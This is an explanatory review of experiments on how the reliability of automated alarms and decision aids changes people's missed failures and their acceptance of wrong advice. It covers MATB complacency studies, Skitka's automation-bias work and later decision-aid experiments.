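# How the reliability of alarms and decision aids affects the errors of the people who use them

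## What counts as reliability, an omission error and a commission error?

Alarm systems and decision aids monitor a process for a person. An alarm system, such as a smoke detector or a cockpit engine-fire warning, signals that something needs attention. A decision aid also recommends what to do, as a navigation device does for a driver or a diagnostic program for a doctor. Engineers introduce these systems largely to reduce human error. None of them is always right, so a person usually remains in place to catch their mistakes. Psychologists have studied this arrangement in experiments since the late 1980s, at first mostly for aviation and later for medicine and AI advice.

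Much of this research is about how people's errors change when the system gets better or worse. A system that fails less often leaves fewer mistakes to catch, but its users may also stop looking for them. The overall effect depends on what researchers count, and some of the basic terms are harder to define than they seem.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of cases in which the system is right, either because it signals a critical event (a hit) or because it stays silent when there is none (a correct rejection). The system is wrong if it stays silent during a critical event (a miss) or signals when there is none (a false alarm).

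Suppose 20 of 100 cases are critical events. One system flags ten of the 20 events and never raises a false alarm. Another flags all 20 but also raises ten false alarms. Both are right in 90 cases, so both are 90% reliable, but their users have to do different things. The first system misses ten events, so its users have to keep watching even when there is no alarm. Users of the second can safely do nothing when there is no alarm, but they need to check every alarm because one in three is false. Researchers therefore distinguish compliance (acting when the system raises an alarm) from reliance (not acting when it is silent).

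Correct rejections cause a further difficulty, because somebody has to decide which non-events to count. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, met this problem when they assessed the conflict probe, software that warns US air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Many pairs of aircraft are never going to come near each other, so they had to decide whether to credit the software for staying quiet about each pair. The probe was right in more than 72% of cases when they counted a generous set of correct rejections, but in less than 39% when they counted none. Controllers generally thought that it raised far too many false or nuisance alerts.

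Many of the monitoring experiments avoid the difficulty by using an alarm whose only errors are misses. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) defines reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detected, so a system with 87.5% reliability misses one malfunction in eight. Correct rejections are not counted in this percentage.

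### Omission errors, commission errors and ignored alarms

An omission error occurs when a person fails to act on a critical event because the system did not flag it. For example, a driver using a navigation device might miss a motorway exit because the device did not announce it, even though the road signs showed it clearly.

A person makes a commission error when they act on a false alarm or follow a wrong recommendation although contrary information is available. For example, a driver follows a navigation device's directions into the wrong end of a one-way street despite a no-entry sign at the corner.

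The clause about contrary information matters, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats the presence of such information as part of the concept. If somebody had stolen the no-entry sign, the driver would have made the same turn and met the same oncoming traffic, but would have had nothing to check the device against. An experiment on these errors therefore has to give people an independent source of information, such as a gauge, and make sure they know about it. The paper also distinguishes people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the system anyway. Counting errors is not enough to tell them apart, because both kinds of driver end up in the one-way street.

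A driver can also make an error when the device is right. If the device has announced nonexistent traffic jams all week, the driver may ignore a real one on Friday. On a score sheet, this looks just like an omission error because an event occurred and the person did nothing, but the causes are nearly opposite. The driver who missed the exit relied too much on the device's silence, whereas this driver had too little trust in its alarm. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and they name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. An experimenter who counts ignored alarms as omission errors therefore combines two effects that could move in opposite directions when reliability changes.

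### The operator miss rate

Even an accurate count of omission errors can mislead, because a better system gives people fewer chances to make them. The operator miss rate corrects for this by measuring the share of the events the system failed to flag that the person also missed. The table uses invented figures for an alarm system that raises no false alarms and a person who acts on everything it flags.

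| | Less reliable alarm | More reliable alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Critical events | 100 | 100 |
| Alarm flags | 60 | 90 |
| Alarm misses | 40 | 10 |
| Person catches, of the events the alarm missed | 30 | 5 |
| Person also misses | 10 | 5 |
| Operator miss rate | 25% | 50% |
| Events left uncaught | 10 | 5 |

In the table, the person with the more reliable alarm is twice as likely to miss a given failure, but half as many events go uncaught. Someone deciding whether to buy the better alarm mainly needs the number of uncaught events, which reflects the person and the alarm together. The operator miss rate matters to anyone counting on the person as a safeguard, because at 100% the person adds no protection, however few events go uncaught. Reports of this research are easy to misread when they give only one of these numbers and leave the reader to assume the other.

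### Complacency and automation bias

Two terms recur in explanations of why people miss failures or follow bad advice. The older one in aviation is complacency. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes a 1981 definition, "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion", and acknowledges that researchers agree little on what complacency is or how to measure it. Because a state of mind is hard to observe, it is more useful to define complacency by behaviour, as checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires, so that its failures can go unnoticed. The standard might be one look at each gauge within the time that a fault stays visible. Without such a standard, a missed event is weak evidence of complacency, because even a driver who tries to read every road sign will sometimes miss one.

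Automation bias means using a system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. It covers both omission and commission errors. Automation bias overlaps with complacency when a person does not look, and Jovchevski and colleagues see little difference between the two in that case. They differ when a person looks at a gauge, finds that it contradicts the system, and sides with the system. That person has checked enough not to be called complacent but has still made a commission error.

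### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Much of the evidence on omission errors comes from one laboratory program, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB). Comstock and Arnegard built it at NASA and described it in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (1992). Its tasks resemble the work of an aircraft crew, but people without pilot training can do them on a desktop computer. The screen shows four tasks at once: steering, fuel management, radio messages and the monitoring of gauges and lights. The experimenter scripts every event in advance and can automate some of the work. The battery is still in use; Vogl et al. (2024) describe a US Army version with the same four tasks.

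For experiments on complacency, researchers usually drop the radio task and automate the gauges. In the procedure Prinzel describes, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross in the middle of a window. The participant also switches eight pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks near 2,500 gallons each as they drain at 800 gallons a minute. These two jobs occupy the participant's hands and eyes more or less continuously.

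The third job is to supervise the automation that monitors four engine gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occur at irregular intervals of 13 to 72 seconds. Each one shifts the pointer on one gauge away from the centre of its scale. Usually the automation detects the fault. A red light comes on, and within four seconds the automation corrects the problem and the light goes out. The participant has nothing to do during this time, and the software blocks the response keys.

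When the automation fails, the pointer shifts in the same way, but no red light appears and the green "OK" light stays on. The participant has ten seconds to notice and press the key for that gauge. A correct press counts as a detection. If the participant presses no key, the gauge resets and the software records a miss. It records a press for the wrong gauge separately, as a detection error.

Reliability in this task is the share of malfunctions that the automation catches, which is 14 of 16 (87.5%) at the high setting and 9 of 16 (56.25%) at the low setting. Prinzel told participants that the automation was not always reliable but did not give them the percentages, and asked them to attend to all three tasks equally.

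The design limits what the experiments can measure in two ways. First, the automation fails only by staying silent, so the task produces omission errors but no commission errors. Second, a ten-minute block contains only two failures at the high setting, compared with seven at the low setting. Overlooking one pointer therefore changes a person's miss rate for the block by 50 percentage points at the high setting and about 14 at the low setting, so researchers have to pool many blocks before the rate for a reliable system is informative.

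### What an imperfect aid does to its users

The best-known demonstration that an aid can produce both omission and commission errors used different but similar software. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared two groups flying a simple simulation, one with a computer aid and one without. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the method and the raw averages.

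Eighty undergraduates, 40 in each group, did three tasks at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a coloured button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges that occasionally ran into a red zone. Over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, 100 events on the map and the gauges needed attention. Half the students also saw messages in a corner of the screen from an "automated monitoring aid", which announced events and showed what to press.

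The aid was wrong 12 times. It failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka's report gives its reliability as 94% for announcing events, 94% for its directives and 88% overall. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in either way and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. All 40 students in the aided group remembered afterwards what they had been told about the instruments.

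Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a news report on the published article, gives the same three percentages.

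The discussion in the NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the silent events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy. The 59% is correct, because it fits the overall score of 88.67 that Skitka reports. That score is the sum of three counts for the aided students: 83.03 of the 88 remaining events handled correctly, 3.56 silent events caught, and 2.08 wrong directives resisted.

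On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it responded correctly 94% of the time, against 82% for students without it. Over all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for the unaided group. So the aid improved performance overall even though it made people far worse at the events it got wrong, much as in the invented table above.

The 3% for unaided students is probably a little too low, because Skitka counted any button press on the silent events, right or wrong, as a sign that the student had noticed. On the 88 other events, only the correct response counted. But the looser rule applied to both groups and can hardly explain a gap of 38 points. The 65% has no counterpart for unaided students, because they had no aid to give them a wrong directive.

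These percentages can vary between experiments. In a second experiment in the same report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that again failed to report six events and gave six wrong directives. They missed 31% of the events it did not report and followed 54% of the wrong directives. Distinguishing the two kinds of error is useful in practice, because teaching students about both beforehand lowered commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59 but did not change omission errors.

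The students in the first experiment underrated the aid, so an inflated opinion of it doesn't easily explain their errors. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were correct; the true figure was 94% for both. They thought roughly one directive in five was wrong, yet they obeyed most of the wrong ones. The report also correlates each student's estimate with that student's errors, which would hint at the effect of reliability if the direction were clear. By the labels in its table, students who thought the aid erred more often made fewer mistakes, but Skitka's commentary gives the opposite interpretation of the same figures.

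Beliefs about an aid's reliability don't show how changing that reliability would affect errors. The experiment compared an aid with no aid at only one level of reliability, since every student in the aided group had the same aid, which failed in 12 of 100 events. It therefore can't show whether the 41% would have been higher if the aid had failed to alert them twice instead of six times, or lower if it had failed to do so 20 times. Testing this would require people to watch the same gauges with automation that fails at different rates.

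## Do operators miss more failures when the system is more reliable?

People seem to miss a larger share of failures when a system almost never fails. Findings conflict at the lower reliability levels used in many laboratory experiments. A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues did not find the effect, though later writers cite it as evidence. In that experiment, the share of failures people missed depended on whether the automation's reliability stayed the same or kept changing.

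### Constant and variable reliability

The 1993 study consisted of two experiments with 40 participants in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already reported what appears to be the first. In that experiment, 24 adults aged 19 to 43 worked on the MATB with automated gauges for four half-hour sessions, each divided into three ten-minute blocks.

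Some participants had automation of constant reliability, which was high (87.5%) for half of them and low (56.25%) for the other half. The others had automation of variable reliability, which alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives the levels as 88% and 52%, but the 52% must be an error, since each block had 16 malfunctions and no whole number of them is 52% of 16.

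The automation ran for the first 100 minutes and failed 20 times per person when its reliability was constant and high, 70 times when it was constant and low, and 45 times when it varied.

The researchers were mainly interested in constancy. They started from the psychologist Langer's argument that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. If so, people should be least watchful with automation that is imperfect but unchanging. The researchers predicted that the two groups would start out equal and then diverge.

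The results fitted the prediction. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the other 11, people with variable reliability detected significantly more failures. After the fourth block, their detection rate was above 80%. Overall, they detected 82% of the failures, while people with constant reliability detected 33%.

The last 20 minutes are the most convincing part of the experiment. The researchers switched off the gauge automation, so everyone had to detect the same 32 malfunctions unaided, and the groups differed only in their earlier experience. People whose automation had had constant reliability detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group. Whatever habit they had formed in the first 100 minutes persisted after the automation was switched off.

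The results rule out several other explanations. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates when they watched the gauges without automation. They also responded equally fast. The people whose automation varied in reliability did as well as the others at steering and fuel management, so they did not catch more failures by neglecting those tasks.

The researchers' instructions complicate the 33%. Before the main experiment, they told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges would be automated. They added that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Both groups heard this, so it cannot explain the gap between them. But it may have lowered detection in both, and participants who neglected the gauges were partly doing as asked.

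### High and low reliability

The comparison between the two constant levels bears most directly on reliability, and the researchers found no significant difference there. They called this somewhat surprising in their 1992 report. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block were apparently not much better at catching any given one than people whose automation missed two. But if the researchers split the 24 participants evenly, each of these subgroups had only six people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

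Later papers describe this experiment in nearly opposite ways. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, write that complacency was greatest when reliability was high and constant. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, list it among studies suggesting that people adjust their monitoring to reliability almost optimally. Neither description fits well. Whether reliability was constant made a large difference, but the researchers could not establish that its level mattered. Near-optimal adjustment is also hard to reconcile with the fact that people with constant automation missed two in three of its failures, even though for half of these people it failed to signal almost half of the malfunctions.

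Other experiments did find that the level of reliability matters. May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied it in another study in 1993. According to Merritt and colleagues' summary, participants detected more failures when reliability was lower, but even then they did worse than people who monitored without automation. So having automation at all may make people miss more failures, and making it more reliable may add to the effect. Skitka and colleagues also found worse performance with automation when they compared students with and without an aid.

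Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) again compared constant and variable reliability and, unlike the 1993 study, found a significant difference between high and low constant reliability. Both results are compatible with a real effect of modest size, because a small experiment often fails to detect a difference that exists.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh of Banaras Hindu University tested 120 people without pilot training. They compared three reliability conditions and gave participants either 30 or 60 minutes of training on the automation. High constant reliability increased complacency, which they defined as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. The sample was five times as large as the 1992 report's, so this is better evidence that the level of reliability has an effect than the earlier result is that it doesn't.

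Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, found the same advantage for variable reliability. Six participants had automation that was always 87.5% reliable, and six had automation that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Only the people with constant reliability monitored poorly. But the alternating automation was also less reliable on average, at about 72%, and so gave people more failures to find. This experiment alone cannot show whether they benefited from the changes in reliability or from the lower average. The 1993 study can help separate these explanations because it included people whose automation had constantly low reliability, and they monitored about as poorly as those whose automation had constantly high reliability.

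The more recent *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) found that people detected failures about equally well whether a display's automation was 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Each of the 96 participants watched several displays at once. They looked at the displays about equally often, although anyone who had worked out which one was least reliable would have done better to watch it more closely.

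This result is hard to compare with the earlier ones because most of those experiments gave each person only one level of reliability, so they could settle into a general level of watchfulness. Here each person saw all three levels side by side and had to keep track of each display's reliability separately. They may never have learned how reliable each display was. The experiment is good evidence that people do not automatically match their checking of each display to its reliability, but weaker evidence about what would happen if all the displays became more reliable together.

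Operators may also fail to notice that a system has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment in which 60 people used an aid that was initially right 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points. When the drop was small, people were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90% than if it had started at 75%.

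A drop from 90% to 85% increases the number of errors by half, while a drop from 75% to 70% increases it by only a fifth, so in this respect the change should be easier to notice with the better aid. Yet people who started at 75% made more reports. Some of these extra reports may reflect a general readiness to report rather than better detection of the decline, because a less reliable aid gives people more errors to complain about even when its reliability hasn't changed.

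### Systems that almost never fail

Even at the "high" reliability level in the early experiments, the system missed one malfunction in eight, which is poor for an alarm. The 1992 report suggested that complacency could limit performance in a total failure even if reliability were between 99% and 100%, but it did not test this.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) came much closer to that range. In its two experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and watched several displays for failures. An automated system detected and resolved most of the problems on these displays. Its reliability was 87%, 98% or 99.7%, so it missed about one problem in 8, 50 or 333.

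The participants worked through three sessions of about 100 minutes each. Bailey and Scerbo varied how much thought the displays demanded, to compare easy and difficult monitoring. They also tested whether people would catch a single unexpected failure and measured trust in the system with a questionnaire.

According to Onnasch and colleagues, people with more reliable systems detected fewer of the failures and took longer to respond to problems the system had not flagged. Bailey and Scerbo conclude that realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" people's ability to monitor. This evidence is the strongest support for the idea that a better system makes its users worse at catching its failures, partly because it covers the range of reliability that designers would want in a safety system.

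Experience made monitoring worse. Bailey and Scerbo's abstract states that monitoring declined as people gained experience with the system. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), also describes two experiments of this kind and reports a continuing decline with highly reliable systems. Onnasch and colleagues write that time on task had no effect on Bailey and Scerbo's results, but the researchers' own account is the better guide. Onnasch and colleagues may have meant only that practice did not help, since they add that even people with more experience did not adapt appropriately to the system's imperfection.

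The role of trust is less certain. As reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring declined, and Bailey writes in the abstract that monitoring decreased as trust increased. However, Bailey and Scerbo found a link between trust and poor monitoring only when they pooled the two experiments. The larger sample may have revealed a link too weak to detect in either experiment alone. But pooling also mixed people who used systems of different reliability. Since reliability affected both trust and monitoring, the two would tend to be correlated in the pooled sample even if trust had no effect on monitoring.

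### A single failure

Very reliable systems are hard to study in experiments because they rarely fail. At the MATB's usual pace of 16 malfunctions in ten minutes, automation with 99.7% reliability would fail about once in three and a half hours. A participant might see only one failure during an experiment, and either catch it or miss it. Some researchers have accepted this limit and designed their experiments around a single failure.

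Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied this question with an automated monitoring system. People who worked with the highly reliable system detected fewer of the failures it missed. Onnasch and colleagues cite this result as earlier support for Bailey and Scerbo, who found the same pattern.

De Waard and colleagues (1999) put drivers in a simulated car controlled by an automated highway system, then had the system fail in an emergency. About half of the drivers did not take back control. The study did not include a less reliable system for comparison, so we can't tell whether drivers would have responded better if failures had been more common.

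Single-failure experiments also measure something slightly different from the early MATB studies, because people who have already caught several failures know what one looks like. Someone who meets the only failure in an experiment lacks that experience, and may miss it out of surprise as well as inattention. The distinction may not matter much to someone designing a real system, because a system that hardly ever fails will always surprise its users. But it matters for explaining why people miss failures, since a few practice failures might help with surprise but do little for inattention.

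Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found no such problem in an earlier experiment that compared people doing a simulated air traffic control task with and without a computer aid. When the aid failed, the people using it were not reliably worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft. These participants had only one display to watch, which is an important difference from the MATB experiments.

The table compares four of the experiments. The numbers of failures for the first two are based on an assumed 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block and exclude the last 20 minutes, when the automation was off.

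| Experiment | Reliability | Participants | Failures per participant | Detection of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, first experiment, constant | 56.25% or 87.5% | 24, including the variable group | 70 or 20 | 33%; no significant difference between levels |
| Same experiment, variable | Alternating between 56.25% and 87.5% | Included above | 45 | 82% |
| Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, variable | Alternating between 56.25% and 87.5% | 6 | 45 | Efficient |
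| Same experiment, constant | 87.5% | 6 | 20 | Inefficient |
| *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* | 70%, 85% and 95% on different displays | 96 | Both misses and false alarms | About the same at each level |
| Bailey and Scerbo | 87%, 98% and 99.7% | Two groups, one for each experiment | Included a test with a single failure | Worse at higher reliability |

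### When the effect appears

Most of the clear effects come from studies in which people had other tasks. In the second experiment of the 1993 study, Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the gauges to monitor, and they detected nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was. The lack of other tasks may also explain why Thackray and Touchstone found no effect, since a person with one display and no other duties has little reason to look away, even when the automation is very good.

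In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants watched the gauges without help while the researchers automated either the steering or the fuel task for ten minutes at a time. With one task fewer, participants responded faster to the gauges. They also seemed to respond more accurately, though this improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. When the steering was automated, the gain in accuracy faded with practice, perhaps because people had become good enough to manage all the tasks. In the 2019 experiment with several displays, participants detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

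Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre to test whether people miss failures simply because they are looking at another part of the screen. People whose automation had constant reliability still monitored poorly. Merritt and colleagues mention another experiment in which the same remedy failed. Other tasks therefore seem to draw people's attention as well as their gaze, so better screen layout alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

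People also seem to miss more failures when reliability is constant than when it varies, at least at the levels used in the early experiments. Ordinary alarms are closer to the constant condition, since their reliability doesn't usually change much every ten minutes. The good performance of people with variable automation is therefore weak evidence that users of real systems will do well. Experiments that raise and lower reliability within a session may also understate how many failures people would miss with a steady system, because the changes themselves may keep people alert.

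The type of display also affects how well people detect failures. People can see at a glance that a pointer has moved away from the centre of its scale, but they can detect other failures only by comparing several readings or working something out. Bailey found that the complexity of the monitoring task was one of the most important influences on performance. People did worse on the more demanding displays, and kept getting worse on them with experience. Studies that use an easy gauge task may therefore underestimate how often people miss failures in systems that take effort to check.

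Complacency does not appear to be limited to novices. Although many of the participants in these experiments had no pilot training, Merritt and colleagues report that researchers have observed complacency in experts too. They also note that it is more likely with highly reliable systems when people get no explanation of the system's behaviour. A pilot or plant operator with several jobs to do, a steady system and displays that are hard to check is therefore in much the same position as the participants who missed the most failures.

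## Do people accept more wrong recommendations from a more reliable aid?

The evidence here is weaker than the evidence on missed failures. People accepted more wrong advice from the more reliable aid in some experiments, but researchers found no clear difference in others. Few experiments have compared aids that are right more than 90% of the time. Whether an aid gives recommendations or only information may matter as much as its reliability, because a wrong recommendation often does more harm than wrong information.

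### Matching units to targets

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran one of the best-known experiments on wrong advice. Eighteen participants matched friendly units to enemy targets under time pressure in a simulated military task, sometimes without help and sometimes with one of four kinds of computer support.

One kind was information automation, which presented the facts about the possible pairings but left the choice to the participant. The other three were forms of decision automation. One ranked all the pairings, another offered a short list of the best ones, and the third recommended a single pairing. The support was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

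Participants chose correctly 89% of the time without the aid but only 70% of the time when the aid was wrong. When the aid was right, it mainly helped them choose faster.

How much accuracy participants lost when the automation was wrong depended on both its kind and its reliability. At 80% reliability, they lost more with decision automation than with information automation. At 60%, both kinds reduced accuracy when they were wrong.

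*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment for the idea that failures have more severe consequences in highly reliable systems. The interaction alone doesn't establish this. Suppose wrong recommendations lowered performance by 20 percentage points at both levels of reliability, while wrong information lowered it by 20 points at 60% reliability and by five at 80%. The gap between the two kinds of help would then appear only at 80%, even though people handled wrong recommendations equally well at both levels. Showing that reliability made people worse at handling wrong recommendations would require comparing the same form of decision automation at 60% and at 80%.

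The researchers also measured the accuracy of decisions and did not count commission errors directly. A participant who rejected the aid's pairing but chose another wrong one made an inaccurate decision without following the aid, and participants got 11% of decisions wrong when they had no aid. The 30% error rate is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often participants followed wrong help. That limit is far below the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students obeyed in the flight simulation, so the rate evidently varies a good deal from task to task.

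### The first wrong recommendation

Participants in the 2007 experiment did worse the first time the aid was wrong than the times it was wrong after that. Surprise is an obvious explanation for this first-failure effect.

Other experiments have not found the effect. One reason may be that participants who know from practice how an aid goes wrong are no longer surprised when it does. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who had met wrong advice during training checked later advice more thoroughly. The effect is also hard to measure because each person can have only one first failure, so in a small experiment a few lucky or unlucky choices can create the effect or hide it.

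First failures can also distort comparisons between reliable and unreliable aids. Suppose everyone accepts the first wrong recommendation they receive and a quarter of the wrong ones that follow. Out of 20 recommendations, an aid with 80% reliability gives four wrong ones, and people accept an average of 1.75 of them (44%). An aid with 60% reliability gives eight wrong ones, and people accept an average of 2.75 (34%). The more reliable aid appears to make people more gullible only because the first error makes up a larger share of its errors. People respond to the first, second and third errors in the same way with both aids. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only the first few errors in each group.

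### Accepting more advice or judging it less well

People may accept more wrong advice because they have become more willing to accept advice of any kind, or because they have become worse at telling wrong advice from right.

Suppose someone receives 200 recommendations and can look at the evidence behind each one, but judges it imperfectly. Of every 100 right recommendations, 75 look fine, 20 look slightly suspicious and five look very suspicious. Of every 100 wrong ones, 20 look fine, 30 look slightly suspicious and 50 look very suspicious.

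If the aid is right half the time, 30 of the 50 slightly suspicious recommendations the person sees will be wrong, so it makes sense to reject them along with the very suspicious ones. If the aid is right 90% of the time, only six of the 42 slightly suspicious recommendations will be wrong, so it makes sense to accept them, at least if rejecting good advice does as much harm as accepting bad advice.

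The table shows the result. Its third row describes a person who has become worse at spotting wrong advice but accepts right advice no more often than before.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right 50% of the time | 75% | 20% |
| Aid right 90% of the time, person readier to accept advice | 95% | 50% |
| Aid right 90% of the time, person worse at judging advice | 75% | 50% |

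The person in the middle row accepts wrong advice two and a half times as often as before, but sees the evidence just as well. An experimenter who reported only the last column could not tell this person apart from the one in the bottom row.

The difference affects how to reduce the errors. Warning the person in the middle row to be more suspicious would lead them to reject more wrong advice, but also more right advice. The person in the bottom row needs help judging the evidence, and could then reject more wrong advice without rejecting any more right advice.

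### Choosing between a computer and a gauge

Skitka's report to NASA also contains three questionnaire studies of how readily people accept advice. The only evidence the students had was two conflicting sources and a statement of how reliable each source was.

In one study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. After a loud bang and a smell of smoke, the flight computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off. The gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied in the reliability of the computer, the reliability of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. The three reliability levels were 50%, 80% and a top level that Skitka gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others.

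The students were more likely to follow the computer when its stated reliability was higher, and the same was true of the gauges. When the two were equally reliable, the students had no significant preference. The distance to the airport made no difference to their choice, although turning off the wrong engine would be much more dangerous far from a runway.

The students behind this average fell into two clusters. One followed the computer in about 12 of the 18 choices and the other in about six, even though the versions as a whole favoured neither the computer nor the gauges.

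Given these answers, students who knew that the instruments were always accurate would presumably have sided with them on a questionnaire, yet in the simulator they followed most of the wrong directives. Skitka concludes that they made these commission errors because they had not checked the instruments, rather than because they had checked them and believed the aid anyway. That is plausible, but a questionnaire gives people time to compare two percentages, whereas a student who is steering with one hand might notice the conflict on a gauge and still not stop to think about which source is better.

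In the other two questionnaires, students again tended to follow the more reliable source, but they also tended to follow whichever source called for action. In one, 69 students imagined driving home at night when either the car's computer or its gauges indicated engine trouble and the other source indicated none. In the second, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor that might be overheating.

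This preference was strong in the reactor study, which tested only two levels of reliability, 80% and 90%. The average scores Skitka reports imply that students followed the computer in 68% of choices when it recommended shutting the reactor down, but in only 31% when the gauges indicated trouble and the computer did not. They were most inclined to shut the reactor down when a mistake could release radioactivity. In the car study, students favoured pulling over in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one.

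A preference for action complicates most research on commission errors. In the simulator, the aid recommended pressing a button, while the instruments generally showed that students should do nothing or press a different one. Some students may have followed the aid partly because pressing a button seemed safer than ignoring a warning. A researcher could easily mistake this preference for trust in the aid, and it might not change at all if the aid became more reliable.

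### Learning how good an aid is

The questionnaires show how people respond to a stated percentage. In most real settings, people have to form their own impression of an aid as they use it, and they can examine the case themselves.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. The participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The better choice depended on how quickly each vehicle would arrive, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could discover it. These factors had different weights on each mission, and hazards such as thunderstorms could change any of them.

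The aid recommended one vehicle as "Plan A" and the other as the alternative. It made mistakes by leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect. Participants could find these mistakes because the map showed every hazard and its size. Half of the participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. The other half had a more transparent display, which also showed the hazards the aid had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each one.

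When all participants were analysed together, they did not accept significantly more wrong recommendations from the more reliable aid. However, participants with the more transparent display accepted 35% of the wrong recommendations from the more reliable aid, compared with 24% from the less reliable one. Participants with the simpler display accepted 33% of the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations, and the aid's reliability made no significant difference to them.

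The 65% and the 67% are nearly the same, and the researchers found no significant interaction between transparency and reliability, so the results don't show that transparency makes a reliable aid more dangerous. The 11-point gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its p-value of .02 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .04. The gap is tentative evidence that people accept more wrong advice from a reliable aid, and the abstract's phrase "the misuse associated with high-reliability automation" is firmer than the results justify.

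The experiment measured the effect with few wrong recommendations. At 90% reliability, the aid made mistakes on 12 of the 120 missions, and on some of these it still recommended the better vehicle. Each participant's rejection rate at this level is therefore based on fewer than 12 decisions, compared with up to 42 at 65% reliability.

People responded correctly to 93% of the right recommendations from the more reliable aid and 88% of those from the less reliable one. The whole difference came from people with the simpler display. Gegoff and colleagues counted a response as correct only if the participant accepted the recommendation and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. The lower figure therefore does not necessarily mean that people rejected more good advice, since they may have chosen the right vehicle but misjudged the information.

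That scoring rule makes it hard to tell whether participants had become more willing to accept advice or worse at judging it. People with the transparent display accepted more wrong advice, while their responses to right advice hardly changed, which resembles the bottom row of the invented table. But they were already responding correctly to about 94% of the right advice, so they had little room to improve.

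The researchers had also described one aid to participants as "highly reliable" and the other as "only reasonably reliable", so the groups may have differed as early as the first mission, before anyone had used the aid. Participants with the better aid averaged 14.3 seconds on correct decisions, compared with 17.2 seconds for the others. They may have checked less, although good information may simply be quicker to check.

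Gegoff and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment, in which the pattern was clearer. People managed a swarm of uncrewed vehicles with an aid that was right 70% or 90% of the time. Those with the better aid accepted more right advice and more wrong advice, and they more often accepted advice without verifying it. One would expect this if higher reliability mainly makes people more willing to accept whatever the aid recommends.

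### Circles and ellipses

Zhang and colleagues studied a much simpler judgement, which let them collect many more wrong recommendations. Thirty-six students looked at a shape on a screen and had up to two seconds to decide whether it was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In two of the three sessions, a small cartoon figure above the shape suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and the other 50%. The students did 400 trials in each session and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

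Students were significantly less accurate when the 82% aid's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. With the 50% aid, their accuracy did not differ significantly between right and wrong suggestions. This is good evidence that people give more weight to a better aid, but the comparison is extreme. In a choice between two answers, an aid that is right half the time is no more informative than a coin toss, and students did well to ignore it. We can't tell from this result whether people would accept more wrong advice if a useful aid improved from 82% to 95%.

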